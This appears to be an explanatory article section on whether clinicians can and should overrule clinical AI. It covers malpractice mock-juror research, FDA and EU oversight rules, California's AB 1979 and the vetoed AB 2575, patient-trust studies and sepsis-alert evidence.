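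Clinicians sometimes have more influence over whether a hospital keeps a system than over a single alert. In 2023 UC Davis began piloting BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Managers suggested it could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe objected that those measurements change late in such a stroke, and that the sensor couldn't pick up earlier signs such as slurred speech. The union's contract gave her, as a union representative, the right to a formal discussion with the hospital. UC Davis ran the sensor alongside its existing monitors for about a year, which let it compare them without any nurse having to win an argument at the bedside. It then dropped the sensor because its alerts offered no clear advantage. Beebe says that nurses had noticed the sickest patients' decline much faster than the sensor did.

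### What jurors make of a missed brain bleed

Fear of a lawsuit can also discourage a clinician from overruling an AI. In *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave 282 mock jurors a hypothetical case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. In one version she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other she also read it beforehand.

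Nearly 75% of the jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when she had read it twice. A breach means that she fell short of what a reasonably careful radiologist would have done. If the two groups were about the same size, the confidence interval for the 22-point difference would be roughly 11 to 33 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

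The jurors probably took the first reading as a sign of care. They may also have found it easier to forgive a radiologist who had looked twice and seen nothing either time. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, which is an odd explanation because the radiologist contradicted the AI in both versions.

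In both versions, more than half of the jurors blamed the radiologist, which gives her a reason to agree with an AI's alarm. Suppose she should order a follow-up scan if the risk of a bleed is above 1%, the same threshold as for the boy's blood test. If the prospect of a lawsuit makes a missed bleed seem twice as bad to her, and an unnecessary scan has no downside for her personally, her threshold falls to about 0.5%. She will then accept some alarms that she has good reason to reject.

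The incentive is different when the AI gives an all-clear. If the boy's doctor overrules the low rating and orders a blood test that comes back normal, she has little to fear from a court. If she sends him home and he has meningitis, his parents may sue. Fear of liability therefore gives her a reason to order the test, while the shortage of beds and the full waiting room give her reasons to accept the rating. AJMC points out that nobody knows whether reading a scan twice would reduce a radiologist's liability when the AI also missed the abnormality.

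Michael Bernstein, who led the study, told AJMC that people tend to believe AI is more accurate than it is. He thinks this could explain why they blame a radiologist more for missing something an AI flagged than for the same miss when no AI was used. In some of the team's other experiments, people who knew the AI's error rate were more sympathetic to the radiologist. That is reasonable, because if 19 of every 20 alarms are false, a radiologist who rejects one has not necessarily been careless.

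Mock jurors' verdicts may differ from those in real trials, where jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate before they decide. If the result holds in court, radiologists will have a legal reason to read scans before they see the AI's answer, which would also preserve their independence. Reading first would take more time, and a hurried radiologist could glance at the scan just so that the record showed two readings. We can't infer from the jurors' verdicts whether the first reading makes a missed bleed less likely.

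### American rules on reviewing the AI's basis

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To be excluded, software must not analyse medical images or signals, so AI that reads X-rays is still a device. The software must also work with medical information and give its recommendations to health professionals. It must be intended to let them "independently review the basis for such recommendations", in the words of the law quoted by Hooper Lundy, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

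The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now applies this exemption. The current version, issued on 29 January 2026, replaced one published three weeks earlier. Hooper Lundy explains that, under the new policy, the FDA will not enforce its device requirements against certain software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. According to National Law Review, the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Considering urgency makes sense, because a doctor with two minutes to act can't review much.

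The exemption relies on the clinician to check the software. The FDA doesn't regulate a product if the developer intends it to let her see why it made a recommendation. This test doesn't establish that she will have time to review the reasons, or that she will notice a mistake if she does. The experiments on explanations showed that many clinicians follow wrong advice even when they can see the reasons for it. If the FDA hasn't examined a product and the clinician doesn't review its advice properly, the patient may have no effective protection.

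Being able to review the basis for the fever software's score would also do little for the boy. His doctor could find nothing wrong with it and still be uneasy about something the software never measured. The American rule gives her a chance to find faults in the software's reasoning, but she would still need permission to act on what that reasoning leaves out, and a bed for him.

### Human oversight in Europe

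The European Union's AI Act deals with overruling more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has deferred these requirements until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

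Authority would have helped Hart more than the other requirements. He was competent and knew that the alert could lead to the wrong treatment, but the charge nurse outranked him. A hospital could still formally satisfy much of the law by naming a senior doctor as the overseer, without giving the nurse who sees the patient any more power.

The trial of doctors trained to use AI in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. Article 14 would provide a working check only if hospitals also tested whether the clinicians overseeing the AI caught its errors, for example by comparing their answers before and after they saw the AI's.

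### A right to overrule, and a veto

American states have done more to regulate insurers than to protect clinicians who disagree with an AI. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) reviews recent state laws passed up to May 2026, and none of them gives a nurse or doctor at the bedside a right to overrule an AI. Washington prohibited health insurers from relying solely on AI to deny care when they decide whether to approve treatment in advance. An insurer could satisfy that ban by having someone approve every refusal without reading it. Utah went further and required the professionals who refuse such requests to use their own medical judgement, separate from the AI's recommendation, though a regulator would find it hard to tell an independent judgement from a quick signature.

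California came closer in September 2026, when two bills reached Governor Gavin Newsom. He signed one, AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), the law requires hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to preserve clinicians' ability to use independent professional judgement when an AI informs a patient's care. It also prohibits them from using AI alone to perform any clinical task that requires a licence.

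Much will depend on what counts as a reasonable step. Giving nurses ten minutes to reassess a patient before a protocol took effect would support a working check, but a hospital that added "use your own judgement" to the bottom of each alert might also claim to have complied. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language newspaper report, says it is unclear whether the law prohibits any AI now in use. Spokespeople for the bill's author and for the nurses' association that backed it gave no examples.

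Newsom vetoed the other bill, AB 2575, which would have protected people in Hart's position. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it would have required employers to tell workers that they could override an AI's output when they judged this right for the patient. Employers could not have punished a worker "based solely on" the decision to override or rely on the output, and workers who faced retaliation could have complained to the state's labour commissioner.

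Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) gives Newsom's reasons for the veto. He thought the "solely based on" standard was impractical and that the labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical care. The standard would indeed be hard to apply, because a hospital that wanted to punish a nurse for overruling an alert could usually find a second complaint, such as poor record-keeping, and claim that the overruling was not the only reason. An official would also need to know how doctors treat low blood pressure in dialysis patients to decide whether Hart was right about the fluids. These problems are arguments for a better standard and a more expert judge, but they don't show that nurses need no protection.

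AB 2575 also dealt with who pays when an AI is wrong. Suppose the fever software misses an infection, the doctor accepts its rating and the parents sue the developer. The developer might reply that the doctor's failure to overrule the rating was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between the developer's fault and the harm. The bill would have barred developers, and those who select or deploy the software, from using this defence. National Nurses United, a nurses' union, supported the bill partly because it would make it harder for these parties to evade accountability. Without such a rule, a hospital or developer can benefit from having a clinician in charge to take the blame, even if she has no real chance of catching an error.

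Other proposals would give clinicians some of the same protection. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), introduced by Senator Ed Markey, covers hospitals' policies on overriding AI, punishment by employers and protection for whistleblowers. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* (2026), as filed in February, would require training for nurses in an AI's known failure modes and access to the data and main factors behind its recommendations. Nurses need help noticing errors, which the Illinois bill would do more to provide, as well as protection once they notice one, for which Markey's bill would do more.

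### What patients want

Patients seem to care whether the doctor reaches her own view. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which members of the German public imagined themselves as patients in four eye consultations. In the first experiment, with 489 participants, the doctor used no AI, an AI that only highlighted features in images of the eye, or one that also suggested a diagnosis. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in the doctor's decisions at 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with the highlighting and 5.00 with the suggested diagnosis. When the researchers asked what would increase their trust, some suggested that the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

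The second experiment, with 570 participants, tested this idea. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, trust was 0.64 points lower if the AI suggested a diagnosis than if it only highlighted features. When the doctor assessed the images first, the published estimates imply a gap of 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant. Assessing first made almost no difference to trust in the highlighting AI, but it raised trust in the AI that suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor might otherwise have simply copied.

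The participants were about 25 years old on average, mostly women, and largely from university subject pools, so older patients with serious eye disease might react differently. Their stated willingness to follow the doctor's advice varied less than their trust did, and in the first experiment it did not differ significantly between the three groups. The researchers deliberately left out whether the doctor and the AI agreed, so the results don't show how a patient would feel about a doctor who overruled the AI.

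German patients who discussed AI in radiology had similar wishes. *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (Karger, 2026) reports on seven focus groups held with 34 patients in 2022 and 2023. The patients were open to AI supporting doctors but feared that doctors would trust it too much. They wanted the doctor to make an independent diagnosis that took account of them as individuals, and to keep feeling responsible for them. They were unusually well educated and had a fairly high affinity for technology, so they may have been more receptive to AI than most patients.

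Some of them also wanted the AI to be much more accurate than doctors, and one suggested "99 or so". If an AI diagnosed 99% of patients correctly and a doctor 80%, with independent errors, the AI would be wrong in only about 4% of their disagreements. If patients got both wishes, the doctor's independent diagnosis should seldom prevail over the AI's. It could still be useful, since a disagreement would be a reason to look again, but patients may not realise how rarely it should determine the final diagnosis.

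### Freedom to discard good advice

Hospitals object that clinicians who can overrule an AI as they please will discard advice that would have saved a patient. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from a coalition that included doctors' groups and health plans, warned that the bill would let workers override an AI without review or supervision. The letter also argued that hospitals would face liability if they used peer review or discipline to correct a worker's mistake.

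The letter contains no data, but experiments give the first objection some support. The German dermatologists, for example, rarely gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right. The letter's position is harder to reconcile with its own assurance that health professionals already "retain full oversight and responsibility". If they do, they must already be able to override the AI, and the bill would mainly have protected them from punishment for doing so.

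Evidence from hospitals suggests that acting slowly on a correct alert can delay a patient's treatment. The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports on TREWS, a system that warns of sepsis. Among patients with sepsis, doctors ordered the first antibiotic nearly two hours sooner when someone had confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and how their illness appeared, but doctors may still have confirmed alerts fastest for patients they already suspected of having sepsis and would have treated quickly anyway. Albert Wu, one of the researchers, said that most earlier systems of this kind had been wrong much more often than right, so many clinicians had good reason to ignore them.

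There is far less evidence about how often clinicians overrule AI in everyday work, and how often they are right to. To find out, a hospital would have to record each decision to follow or overrule an alert, and then check whether the patient had sepsis. Counting overrulings would not be enough, because if half of the alerts on Mitchell's ward are false, nurses who judged every alert correctly would reject half of them, and a ward that rejected none would be doing something wrong. Nurses who expect punishment for overruling may avoid it or not record it, so the hospital would also have to convince them that an honest mistake wouldn't count against them.

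This would answer part of the hospital association's second objection. A hospital can promise not to punish a nurse merely for overruling an AI and still review the case with her afterwards. If she overruled ten alerts last month and eight of those patients had sepsis, she needs training, and the hospital needs to notice the pattern to protect her patients. If only one of the ten had sepsis, the hospital should also examine the software.

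How much freedom a clinician should have also depends on what she wants to do. Hart wanted to withhold a treatment that could have saved the woman if he was mistaken, so it was reasonable to expect a reason from him and to have a doctor consider it quickly. The boy's doctor wants to add a blood test and a few hours of observation, which will do the boy little harm if she is wrong. A clinic could let any doctor or nurse order such precautions on a gut feeling alone, but require a second opinion before anyone withholds treatment the AI has prompted. It could also keep a bed free for children it would otherwise send home for lack of space.
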